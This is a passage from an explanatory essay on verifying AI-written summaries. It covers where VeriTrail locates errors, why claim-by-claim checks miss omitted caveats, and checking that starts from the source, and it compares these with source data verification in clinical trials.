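In the book summaries, 47 per cent of the errors that VeriTrail correctly identified appeared to enter in the layer just before the final summary, 32 per cent in the final summary and 20 per cent in the first layer. Human annotators had judged only the final claims, so Metropolitansky and Larson could test whether different versions of VeriTrail agreed on these proportions, but not whether the locations were right.

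The checker can lose context in the same way as a summariser. In one case, VeriTrail rejected a true claim about falling sales of Nike clothing in North America. The model had selected the sentence about the fall but left out the heading, several lines earlier, that named the region.

### Caveats that the summary leaves out

Like any faithfulness check, VeriTrail can test only the claims a text makes. When Wanner and colleagues deleted the key fact from answers to open-ended questions, the share of supported claims fell only from 83.62 to 83.58 per cent.

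A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, discusses Chan and colleagues' observation that readers infer more from a claim than its evidence supports. For example, a brief might truthfully say that the drug lowered blood pressure and that nobody in the trial had a serious reaction. A doctor who doesn't know that the trial excluded people like her patient could reasonably infer that the drug is safe for him.

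Some checks therefore have to start from the source. The checker lists the facts in the source that could affect the decision, then looks for each one in the summary. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores answers this way, giving more weight to source facts that are relevant and prominent. Wanner and colleagues also measured the share of vital facts from reference documents that appeared in each answer. For questions with a single right answer, deleting the key fact lowered that share from 52.4 to 27.5 per cent.

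The average fell sharply, but the measure would be poor at detecting deletions in individual answers. At least one vital fact was missing from 68.1 per cent of the answers with a deletion, but also from 54.3 per cent of the original answers. The model had not written the answers from the reference documents, so there was little reason to expect every fact to appear. The measure might work better for comparing a summary with the document it summarises.

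Checking only the claims a decision depends on can reduce how much source material the checker has to read. If the drug recommendation depends on two of the thirty documents behind the brief, the checker can read those two in full and skip the others.

The checker also needs to know the decision. If it has only the trial report and the brief, it may treat the kidney exclusion as one of many minor details. If it also knows that the patient has kidney disease, it can check whether anything in the report is a reason not to give him the drug. The answer applies only to this patient, so another agent that uses the same brief for someone else must check again. Even a checker that knows the decision will miss a caveat that appears only in a document nobody retrieved.

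### Source data verification in clinical trials

Clinical trials offer a precedent for selective checking, with measured results. In source data verification, monitors compare a trial's data with patients' medical records. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Covid-19 trial that did this only afterwards, when a funder required it. Checking 340,532 data fields from 333 patients cost $6.1 million. Monitors changed 0.36 per cent of the fields, which did not alter the trial's conclusions.

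In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues reached the result in the title by randomly assigning trial sites to the two approaches.

This doesn't mean every summary can go mostly unchecked, since the Covid-19 trial had taken unusual care to record data accurately, with daily checklists, central safety reviews and some automatic data transfer. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, monitors said they feared limited visits would miss systematic errors.

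The Covid-19 monitors also checked the medical records and found a heart attack and a gastrointestinal bleed that nobody had entered in the trial's data. Investigators judged both unrelated to the study drugs.
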